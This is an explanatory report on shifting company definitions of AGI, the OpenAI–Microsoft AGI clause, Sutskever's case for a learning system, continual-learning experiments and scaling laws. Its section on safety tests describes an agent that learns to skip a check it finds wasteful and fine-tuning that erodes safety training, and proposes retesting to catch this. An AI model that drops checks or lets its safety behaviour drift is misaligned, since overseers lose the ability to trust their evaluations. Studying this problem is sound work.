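### What Altman has said about the term

Altman was already avoiding the term AGI in September 2024. His essay *The Intelligence Age* mentions superintelligence but never AGI, as the technology writer M. G. Siegler noticed.

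In the January 2025 interview, Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term". The next day he wrote in a blog post that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and had begun to aim for superintelligence, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’*. Altman could find the term sloppy and still expect to meet its usual meaning, but OpenAI had used at least two definitions by then, so outsiders could not tell which one he expected to meet.

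A month later, Altman gave a third definition. His essay *Three Observations* calls AGI "a weakly defined term" and describes it as a system that can tackle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". This is a lower standard than the Charter's, which required AGI to "outperform" humans at "most" work. By then, the term "superintelligence" covered much of what "AGI" had meant in 2018.

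Altman then began to play down the question of what AGI is. At a conference in June 2025 he said the definition mostly "doesn't matter", because people define AGI differently and often change their own definitions, according to AI Magazine (2025). He added that the rate of progress mattered far more than whether someone declared AGI in 2026 or 2028. That August, when a CNBC interviewer asked whether GPT-5 brought the world closer to AGI, Altman replied that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Newsio (2025).

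OpenAI's other leaders continued to use the term AGI. In April 2026 the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, asked Brockman why the company had given up video generation. Brockman answered that OpenAI had too little computing power even for its two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. The video models also used a different design from the GPT series, and he was sure the GPT series would lead to AGI. For Brockman, the "general" in AGI meant partly that one technology could handle speech, images, text and code. This sense of "general" describes how developers build a system, and a single design could serve many products without matching human performance in any of them.

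That same month, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles for the company: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The Charter uses "AGI" 12 times, while the much longer 2026 document uses it twice and never defines it. The new principles contain no direct equivalent of the Charter's promise to stop competing. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. According to Euronews (2026), the emphasis has also changed in that the new principles make society partly responsible for coming to terms with each new level of AI.

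On a podcast that Sources' *Trailer* dates to 1 September 2026, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". He said that it was "sort of" here or at least close, and that declaring AGI would have no significance. He added that people at OpenAI talked more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". Two days later, Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" as he launched GPT-6 Astra.

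### The automated researcher

OpenAI had meanwhile adopted goals with target dates. In an October 2025 livestream, Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was firmer, saying the company expected to meet those dates. Altman described the two targets as the core of the research programme.

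On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. It defined a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded itself.

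Much of the published evidence concerns how much OpenAI's researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. These figures show that researchers find agents worth running, but not that the agents do good work.

Agents generally completed a growing share of researchers' tasks between January and July. However, a researcher had stepped in at least once in more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities.

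None of this contradicts the announcement, because the definition allows human direction. METR's results on long, checkable tasks also support the claim about task length. OpenAI probably reached the goal by its own definition. But that definition sets no pass mark, such as a minimum share of few-day tasks completed. The word "intern" also suggests someone who gets to know a project over a summer and needs less help by the end, whereas a system could meet the definition without learning anything from one task to the next.

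OpenAI describes its 2028 target as an AI researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. It links this work to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly help build better ones. The company says it does not yet know how to get all the way to recursive self-improvement safely, and that it should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement.

### The Microsoft contract

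For almost seven years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft gave the arrival of AGI direct commercial value. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) collected the public statements about the arrangement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would pay for computing power by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The arrangement therefore covered only technology developed before AGI. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, writes that OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to declare that AGI had arrived. According to Willison, such a declaration would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, while Goldman mentions only that it would have restricted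 Microsoft's access to future technology.

The Charter's definition was too vague for this purpose. In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the two companies defined AGI by profit rather than intelligence. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

The test refers to the ability to generate profit, so someone would have had to forecast what a system could earn. Fletcher and Khan ask whether the AI itself would have to create new economic value or whether ordinary product income minus costs would be enough. In the second case, they argue, the clause only gave Microsoft a period to benefit, perhaps ten years judging by revenue from its Copilot assistant. A very popular chatbot with modest abilities might then count as AGI.

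In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and remain the only cloud company offering customers API access to OpenAI's models. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

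This gave the two companies opposite interests. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) puts the revenue share at 20%. If OpenAI had a hypothetical revenue of $50 billion a year, each year of delay in the panel's verdict would have been worth about $10 billion to Microsoft. An outside panel made it harder for either company to settle the question in its own favour. But the public statements did not disclose the definition the panel would use, so outsiders could not know whether the profit test still applied.

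In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging whether it had been achieved remained the same. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, neither matters any longer. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue through 2030, however far its technology advances, but the total now has a cap. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

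| Date | What depended on AGI | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology | OpenAI's nonprofit board, by later accounts |
| 2023, as reported in 2024 | The same rights, with AGI defined as the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | The board; reports do not explain who would check the forecast |
| October 2025 | Exclusivity, access to research methods and OpenAI's payments | OpenAI, with verification by an expert panel |
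| February 2026 | No change | No change |
| April 2026 | Nothing in the published terms | Nobody |

The April announcement does not mention AGI, so Willison and Ars Technica had to infer that the clause was no longer in effect. Brockman confirmed this in September. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when he was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

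The definition of AGI had also come up in court. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk claimed that GPT-4 and two later versions were already a form of AGI. If a court had accepted this, Microsoft could have lost its rights to models it was already selling.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind had no publicly known contract that depended on AGI, and many of its definitions come from research papers. The papers that Legg co-wrote started with universal intelligence, which is defined without comparison to people. Later ones compared AI with skilled adults in 2023 and with a broad sample of adults in 2026. Legg's own minimum requirement for AGI is that it can do what an ordinary person can do.

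DeepMind has also used different standards at the same time. Fletcher and Khan quote its 2025 description of AGI as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". DeepMind's April 2025 paper on AGI safety focuses on "Exceptional AGI", the 99th-percentile level of the 2023 framework. The higher standard makes sense for a safety plan, which has to cover systems capable enough to be dangerous.

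Hassabis usually sets a higher bar for AGI than Legg does. In interviews in 2025 he described AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have, including those behind the best human inventions. He said he used this standard because the human mind is the only proof that general intelligence is possible. One of his tests is whether a system that knew only the physics available to Einstein could come up with general relativity. Almost no one could do that, so a system might easily meet Legg's minimum and fail Hassabis's test.

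### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The system can use a computer as a remote worker would and spend hours, days or weeks on a task without help. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

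Unlike most other definitions, this one includes the number and speed of the copies. Both depend on how many chips a company has, so the same model could be part of "powerful AI" at a large company but not at a small one. Including them suits Amodei's purpose of describing what AI could do for medicine and the economy, since one genius would change either much less than a million would.

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Fletcher and Khan report that its president, Daniela Amodei, has since made a more modest comparison, rating Claude's coding as on par with that of Anthropic's top engineers, and has suggested that current models might already be a kind of AGI.

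Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for progress accelerated by AI, which applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. In November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so the announcement doesn't show that Claude can already do a researcher's job.

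OpenAI defines its target for an AI researcher by the tasks a system can do, while Anthropic defines its threshold by how fast the technology improves. If computing power were the bottleneck, agents could do many of a researcher's tasks without speeding up progress much. Even so, both companies now watch for much the same event, which Toner and Cotra had recommended naming instead of AGI.

### Meta and Microsoft

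In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, committed the company to building "full general intelligence". He told The Verge that he had no one-sentence definition and that breadth was what mattered to him. In July 2025 he changed the goal to "personal superintelligence", which would help people pursue their own aims. He contrasted it with the view that superintelligence should automate all valuable work. His description of the new goal covers who would control the technology and what they would use it for, but not how capable a system must be to qualify.

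Microsoft changed its goal after a revised agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 allowed it to pursue AGI on its own. Within two weeks, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays under human control and works on particular problems such as medical diagnosis. Suleyman describes AGI as the point where an AI can match people at all tasks, and superintelligence as going far beyond that.

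A system that far surpassed doctors at diagnosis but could do nothing else would be narrow AI, like Deep Blue. Goldman found that some executives in the industry now use "superintelligence" for systems that are superhuman only in a particular field. Other companies, including Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, still use the word in its broader sense, so it is becoming as ambiguous as "AGI".

### DeepSeek and Alibaba

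DeepSeek's stated goal has changed less. In 2023 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that human thought might essentially be a language process, in which case human-like AI could emerge from language models. A year later he listed three routes the company was betting on: mathematics and code, models that handle images and sound as well as text, and natural language. He compared mathematics and code to the board game Go, because they let a system check its own answers and so teach itself.

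In its December 2024 report on its V3 model, DeepSeek says it is trying to "steadily approach the ultimate goal of AGI", but doesn't define the term. It also wants more varied tests, so that developers do not simply optimise for a fixed set of benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1 model, released the following month, followed the first of Liang's three routes by training on problems with checkable answers.

Alibaba has moved further towards the newer vocabulary. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was certain but only a beginning, and that the final goal was superintelligence that can improve itself. American and Chinese companies have made similar changes, although no other company is known to have had a contract like OpenAI's with Microsoft.

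### Why the wording changed

Companies seldom explain why they change a definition, so most explanations rely on timing.

The effect of the Microsoft contract is the best documented. In a footnote to *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that his use of "AGI" was not meant to alter or interpret the definitions in the agreement, which shows he knew that defining the term in public was risky. Goldman cites a Wired report that OpenAI staff debated whether a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare AGI later. The new principles, which mention AGI twice, appeared one day before the April 2026 terms, but that may be a coincidence, since nothing published connects them. The contract cannot explain everything, because Altman called the term irrelevant in September 2026, months after the contract had stopped depending on it.

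Altman attributes the changes to what the companies learned from results. He argued in 2025 that if people from a few years earlier could see the current ChatGPT, most would call it AGI (AI Magazine, 2025). A single threshold is less useful for models that are much better at some tasks than others, and the move to research targets with dates fits this explanation well. The move to superintelligence doesn't fit it well, because a company that had learned to distrust vague goals would have little reason to adopt another one.

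Goldman links the wider retreat from the term AGI to GPT-5, which disappointed many people in August 2025. The reception may have changed the industry's mood, but it cannot have started Altman's doubts, because he had called the term sloppy seven months earlier. Gizmodo says, more cynically, that Altman dismissed AGI when OpenAI needed to play down its competitors' advances, and that the company brought the term back to promote Astra. The second claim is plausible, since a launch is an obvious time for a grand claim. The first is less convincing, because Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" when asked about OpenAI's own new model. He also called it a marketing term two days before the Astra launch, which would be odd in a coordinated campaign.

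Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales suspects a financial motive. He agrees with Altman that AGI is a marketing term, but told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" it in order to keep raising money. OpenAI was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $852 billion. The profit test is good evidence that money shaped at least one definition. But a financial motive could explain both talking about AGI and avoiding it, since either can attract investors. In Goldman's article, the market strategist Shay Boloor calls the retreat from AGI talk "very healthy" because markets reward results over distant promises.

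Fletcher and Khan suggest that company definitions are "political instruments" that draw attention to some abilities and make the company's business model look legitimate. OpenAI, which sells tools for work, defined AGI in terms of work, and Meta, which runs personal apps, wants superintelligence to be personal. These examples fit the suggestion, but companies could instead have built products around what they already thought mattered.

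Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, believes that Altman plays down AGI to avoid regulation while building ever more powerful models. No public document shows this motive. Avoiding the term would also do little to avoid existing laws, whose main thresholds depend on training compute, though it might make new laws less likely by making the technology sound more ordinary. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement is some evidence against Tegmark's claim, because in it OpenAI argues that governments should require companies to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement. But a duty to report is much lighter than a limit on what a company may build, and Tegmark is mainly concerned with such limits.

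## Whether a finished general mind would know every job or learn each one

Most company definitions of AGI describe what a system can do when its developer finishes it. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks this picture is wrong and comes largely from the terms "AGI" and "pre-training". He made this argument in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

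### Sutskever's argument

The two words are "AGI" and "pre-training". The argument runs as follows.

1. The term AGI arose as a reaction to narrow AI. A chess program could beat Kasparov but do nothing else, so people asked for the opposite, an AI that "can just do all the things".
2. Pre-training seemed to deliver this. More of it made a model better at everything, more or less uniformly.
3. Together, the two ideas suggested a finished mind that, after enough pre-training, could already do every job.
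4. By that standard a human being is not an AGI. People have a foundation of skills, but they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning.
5. The goal should therefore be a learner. Sutskever imagines a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little and goes out to become a programmer or a doctor. Release would begin a period of trial and error.

Patel contrasted this with OpenAI's Charter, which he remembered as defining AGI as a system that can do every single job. Sutskever agreed that he was instead proposing a mind that can learn to do every job. The Charter actually requires only "most" economically valuable work, and it doesn't specify how a system acquires its abilities. A learner like the 15-year-old would meet the definition only once it had mastered enough jobs.

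SSI set out in 2024 to build a safe superintelligence without selling weaker products first. When Patel asked in the interview whether that was still the plan, Sutskever said "maybe." Staying out of the market spares a company competitive pressure, but he had come to believe that people need to see powerful AI to understand it. He also calls the learner itself a "superintelligence," although at first it would know little and surpass people only at learning.

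In August 2026, a Hebrew report in Globes described SSI's product as an attempt to overcome the memory limits of current models and let them adapt to a user in real time (Gilad, 2026). *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), also in Globes, said the company had raised $7 billion and "could be" about to unveil the product. SSI had published no research in its first two years, as the Chinese technology site 机器之心 noted in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), so outsiders could not check its approach.

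### How well the steps hold up

Sutskever is right about why the name caught on, but the people who popularised it did not mean a mind that had finished learning. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition required an AGI to keep learning, much like Sutskever's student, and later definitions dropped that requirement.

Whether or not pre-training improves everything, it can't be the source of the idea of a finished mind, which is older. OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months before its first GPT paper, and Gubrud's 1997 definition was already based on whether a machine could take over a person's job. More plausibly, pre-training made a finished mind look achievable. Sutskever adds that companies liked pre-training because it reliably turned more data and computing power into better models, whereas research is a much riskier investment.

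Whether a person counts as an AGI depends on the definition. The Charter and DeepMind's "Competent" level require matching skilled adults in most fields, which no single person could do. But Hendrycks and colleagues' test is designed so that a well-educated adult passes. GPT-5 fell short of AGI on that test partly because it scored zero for memory storage.

Sutskever argues that human learning is worth aiming for because a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. He adds that a 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data that a model has, yet understands what they know more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. One objection is that evolution had already given people much of what they need, such as good vision and movement. Sutskever accepts this for driving but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them.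 He infers that people have a better way of learning. That is a good reply, though programming may draw on much older abilities, such as language and planning. In November 2025, he expected it to take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person.

### Turing's child and Nilsson's educable systems

The idea of building a learner is older than the term AGI. Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, famous for its conversation test, also suggested building a machine that could pass by writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. Greg Brockman told Stratechery that this passage impressed him more than the test did, because a programmer normally has to understand a solution before writing it down, whereas a machine that learns could find solutions nobody understands yet.

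Nils Nilsson's 2005 employment test counts the jobs that machines can do, but a machine could learn those jobs before taking the test. In the same paper, Nilsson argued for "educable" systems, which could learn or be taught any of the thousands of jobs that people do.

The three proposals differ in how much the learner knows at the start. Turing hoped that a child's brain would contain little machinery and a lot of blank space, which would make it easy to program. Nilsson wanted extensive built-in abilities, and Sutskever's student has the general grounding of a bright teenager. The proposals also differ in who corrects the learner. Turing's machine depends heavily on a teacher, whereas Sutskever stresses that people can correct themselves. A new driver, for example, can immediately sense that they are driving badly. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is a value function, which estimates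 partway through a task how well it is going. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends.

### Two systems start the same job

If a system learns fast enough, it may hardly matter whether it could do a job from the start. Suppose an insurer can choose between a finished system and a learner to process 100 claims a week. The finished system gets 80 right every week. The learner gets 40 right in its first week and then improves. In the invented figures below, a slow learner's mistakes fall by a fifth each week and a fast learner's by four fifths.

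| Claims processed correctly | Finished system | Slow learner | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Week 2 | 80 | 52 | 88 |
| Week 6 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Total after 4 weeks | 320 | 223 | 325 |
| Total after 15 weeks | 1,200 | 1,211 | 1,425 |

The fast learner makes up for its bad start within a month, so for most purposes it matters little whether a system can already do a job or can learn to do it. The slow learner needs 15 weeks, so an insurer with a two-month backlog would do better with the finished system. But if the rules on claims then changed, the finished system would keep applying the old ones until its developer updated it.

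Early mistakes also matter more in some jobs than in others. A manager can correct the 60 claims the fast learner gets wrong in its first week, but nobody would accept that record from a pilot, which is why human pilots learn in simulators and under supervision.

If the insurer puts a fast learner in each of 1,000 branches and every copy learns alone, together they make 60,000 mistakes in the first week. If one branch trains the system for a month and the others then copy the result, the insurer avoids almost all of those mistakes.

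Patel added that copies of one model could learn different jobs at the same time and then pool what they had learned, which people can't do. He argued that the model would in effect become superintelligent even if it never improved its own software. Sutskever thought rapid economic growth was likely, but he expected companies to specialise, because it would be expensive to catch a rival that had already spent a great deal on learning litigation, for example. Patel objected that one company could assign a copy to every job, and Sutskever called this a valid argument.

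If Patel is right, the learner would eventually become the finished mind, because the pooled system would know every job. That requires combining lessons from different jobs without their interfering with one another, and whether this is possible depends partly on where the system stores them.

### The case for written memory

Brockman thinks developers may already have most of what they need. In September 2026, Stratechery's interviewer suggested to him that agents had become far more useful once they could write things down, and asked whether AGI would still require a model that learns continuously. Brockman answered that the location of memory, whether in the weights, a scratchpad or somewhere else, is a detail, and that the system's ability to learn from its user and adapt matters more. Two years earlier, he said, people would have insisted on very long contexts, yet a scratchpad with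 a shorter context "just goes unreasonably far".

There are good reasons for this view. People also depend on written memory, and a hospital would be far less competent without its records and checklists. Notes are more practical than changes to the weights in some ways, because an engineer can read, correct or delete them, a thousand copies of the model can load the same file at once, and adding a note leaves the weights unchanged. A current model also starts with far more knowledge than a 15-year-old. It may have to learn only the particulars of a workplace, such as where the files are and what the manager dislikes, and these might fit on a few pages. In that case, an experienced consultant starting a new contract would be a better comparison than Sutskever's student.

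The main doubt is whether notes can teach a skill. A violin teacher could write down everything they know without making the reader a violinist. Someone who has edited a thousand reports notices weak arguments in ways that are hard to put into instructions.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning so that either kind of memory counts:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the system stores outside them, such as notes and saved procedures, e is its latest experience, and U is the rule that updates the system. If the weights are frozen, only s changes. Brockman is betting that good enough updates to s will be sufficient.

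### Experiments with memory outside the weights

A high score after a month of work doesn't prove that a system has learned anything, since it might have scored as well on its first day. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system both with its history and from a fresh start on every problem. Their measure is

gain = (average reward with history − average reward without) ÷ (maximum reward − average reward without)

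If a system scores 0.2 out of 1 without its history and 0.4 with it, its gain is 25%, because its score rose by 0.2 out of a possible 0.8.

The test covers six domains, including poker, software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. In one domain, a system answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure table names, and it scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the system has learned is no longer true.

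Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with its whole history in its context. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad. GPT-5.4, with a playbook it updated after each problem, gained only 8.6% and cost more than any other system. Many systems kept mistaken early assumptions even when feedback contradicted them.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems, but their results are less clear-cut. GPT-5.4 gained 20.2% with a system that extracts and retrieves memories automatically and 20.1% with its full history, and the margins of error are wide.

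A system can keep everything only while it all fits. Each of these tasks lasted for tens of problems, far fewer than a year in a job would involve, and a system that works for longer has to select or condense what it keeps. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which a model kept rewriting its own notes. The notes helped at first, but as the rewriting continued, the model eventually did worse than it did with no memory. The decline came from the accumulated rewriting rather than from any single bad note.

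Sorting the notes may prevent some of this. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, gave a code-repair agent separate memories for different types of task. Changing only which notes the agent retrieved raised its average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. Over 27 further runs with the tasks in random order, separate memories beat one shared memory by 0.063 and beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so the shared memory was slightly worse than not learning. With Patel's pooling, a thousand copies that put all their lessons into one file might therefore do each other more harm than good.

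*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to ordinary employment. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 job roles. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and the agent must pass each level to reach the next. In one task, an engineer's team uses an old version of a computer chip's core. The agent first works out which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, prepares a security review and writes warnings for customers. The weights stay frozen, but the agent keeps its memory from task to task.

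The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. It could revise a failed submission once after getting feedback. These figures are hard to interpret as a measure of learning, because an agent with a constant chance of about 76% of passing each level it reached would also pass 47.7% of the levels, and would complete 26% of the tasks. The later levels are meant to be harder, so Opus 5 may have been learning just fast enough to keep up. Comparing it with a copy whose memory is wiped would show whether it was. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends such comparisons, using the same model, context and amount of computation.

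### Experiments with learning in the weights

Changing the weights avoids the limits of a context window, but new training tends to damage old knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a model new facts and then tested it on unrelated questions. Its score fell by 89% when training could change all the weights, but by 11% when training changed only the few memory slots that the model used unusually heavily for the new facts.

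In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They tested whether the model could both repeat a fact and use it, for example by asking whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

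When training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, the model could answer only 1% of questions about earlier facts by the end. With 24 varied examples per fact, it could answer 46%. The original model got 91% right when the relevant fact was in its prompt. This is good evidence for Brockman's side, although the grading for that figure was more lenient.

Whether the model remembered a fact depended mainly on how it learned the facts that came after it. In another test with ten later facts, the model correctly answered 44% to 48% of questions about the first fact when the later training was varied, and 8% to 9% when it was repetitive. How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference.

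Larger batches have a similar limit. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tested a method that confines each weight to a small range around its original value. After four updates of 500 facts each, the model's recall of the first 500 had fallen to 31% of its original level. The paper estimates that, without consolidating old material, this model could learn only about three times as much over its lifetime as in a first update, and would use up 90% of that capacity within twelve updates.

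*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on the same 8-billion-weight model, and none was best at everything. The model first learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then about biology. One method, which rewrites the model's prompt, quickly raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was lost after the biology stage. Only one method, which trains the model partly to imitate its previous version, finished with all three scores at or above their starting level.

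That same caution was a disadvantage when facts changed. The researchers used monthly copies of Wikipedia to test whether a model could learn new facts without changing the rest. The self-imitating method struggled with the new facts, and its score on unchanged ones fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Rewriting the prompt worked best for new facts but also damaged some old ones. Reinforcement learning was better at separating new facts from unchanged ones, but it failed at predicting share prices from company filings, where the feedback is mostly noise.

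In a final experiment, agents carried out chains of steps in an email program, each step depending on the one before. A written playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success from 0% to 40%. On ten-step chains, almost every attempt failed with either method.

In the experiments, written memory works better than weight updates for facts, at least while the relevant notes are few enough to find. The experiments provide less evidence about skills, and the weight-update results come from models far smaller than the best ones, so a leading laboratory could have better methods. But size alone may not help. *CLaaS* (2026), which proposes a service that updates a model's weights from feedback during use, cites earlier work in which larger models forgot more.

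### What learning after release does to safety tests

A safety test before release examines the starting state, (θ₀, s₀). If the system keeps learning, its users will be using (θₙ, sₙ) six months later, and the test result may no longer apply. Freezing the weights does not solve the problem, because an agent can still note that a check wastes time and may then stop doing it.

The continual learning experiments above measured knowledge and task success, but not whether models still behave safely after the updates. Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning suggests they may not. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples undid much of its safety training. Fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data also weakened it, though less.

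Testers could respond by examining the update rule as well as the model. They could put a system through months of simulated work with misleading feedback and hostile users, then repeat the original tests. After release, they could test it again whenever it had changed by more than a set amount, and keep earlier versions to go back to. Brockman's approach also has a safety advantage, because a person can read an agent's notes more easily than inspect its weights. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, the model came to fail every question about some facts, but a median of 69% of the original boost to the probability of the stated fact remained. A test that only asks questions could therefore miss something a system has retained.

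Copies that learn separately are also harder to test. A thousand copies become a thousand different systems, and testing one gives little information about the rest. Pooling what they learn would leave one system to test, but a single bad lesson could then reach every copy.

Patel argues that most technology becomes safe through real use. Aircraft and the Linux operating system became more reliable because people noticed failures and corrected them. This is a good reason to release a learner gradually, and Sutskever has moved towards that view. But a learner's safety record becomes out of date as the learner changes, whereas an aircraft's record remains good evidence about next month's flights because the aircraft does not change its own design between inspections.

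Rules based on computation would probably miss such changes. Learning from one customer's feedback would use far less than a third of the original training compute, the European threshold for a new model, and keeping notes would use none.

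## Whether more pre-training makes models more general

Sutskever says people came to expect a finished mind partly because more pre-training made models better at everything, more or less uniformly. Researchers can check that claim about pre-training. If it is right, a company that wants AGI mainly needs more text and chips. Otherwise, the company has to choose which abilities to train, which reopens the dispute over which ones matter.

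The best argument for the claim is that next-token prediction rewards almost any kind of knowledge. Sutskever gives the example of a detective novel that ends with the culprit's name, which a model can predict reliably only if it has followed the plot. Other passages call for arithmetic, chemistry or a sense of how angry customers write, so the developer never has to decide what to teach. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers' other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He also claims that surprising new abilities emerge mainly through better prediction, so perplexity could become "a shared benchmark for general intelligence" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

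### Scaling laws

Scaling laws made pre-training look like a safe investment. These formulas, fitted to many cheap training runs, forecast how far the loss will fall as a developer adds weights, data or compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that the loss follows a power law, L ∝ X^(−α), where X is any one of the three and the other two are not in short supply. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, as kube-dojo's *The Scaling Laws* explains, so a developer can extend the line from small models to a large one before paying to train it.

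In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with two of these quantities:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from having limited weights and limited data. Here is the formula applied to two DeepMind models that used roughly the same amount of compute.

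| Model | Weights | Tokens | Extra loss, limited size | Extra loss, limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Gopher was too big for the amount of data it was trained on. Chinchilla, a quarter of the size, had a lower loss and scored higher in 51 of the 57 subjects on a broad exam and lower in only four. Neither model had any post-training, so this is unusually clean evidence that better pre-training improves many abilities at once.

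The returns diminish, however. According to the formula, ten times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between model size and data, would lower the loss from 1.94 to 1.86, and another tenfold increase would lower it only to 1.81.

GPT-3 had already made the link between scale and generality look convincing. In 2020, Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes and found that the larger ones made better use of examples in the prompt. After seeing a few sums, the largest model got about 80% of three-digit additions right, while the second largest, with 13 billion weights, got fewer than 10%. But scale did not improve everything, and even the largest model did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

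### Why a lower loss is not the same as broader ability

The loss is an average, so it doesn't show where a model has improved. Suppose a test collection is 80% prose and 20% code, and a model has a loss of 2.0 on each. If more training on code cuts the loss on code to 1.5 and leaves prose unchanged, the overall loss falls to 1.9. It would also be 1.9 if the loss had fallen by 0.1 on both prose and code.

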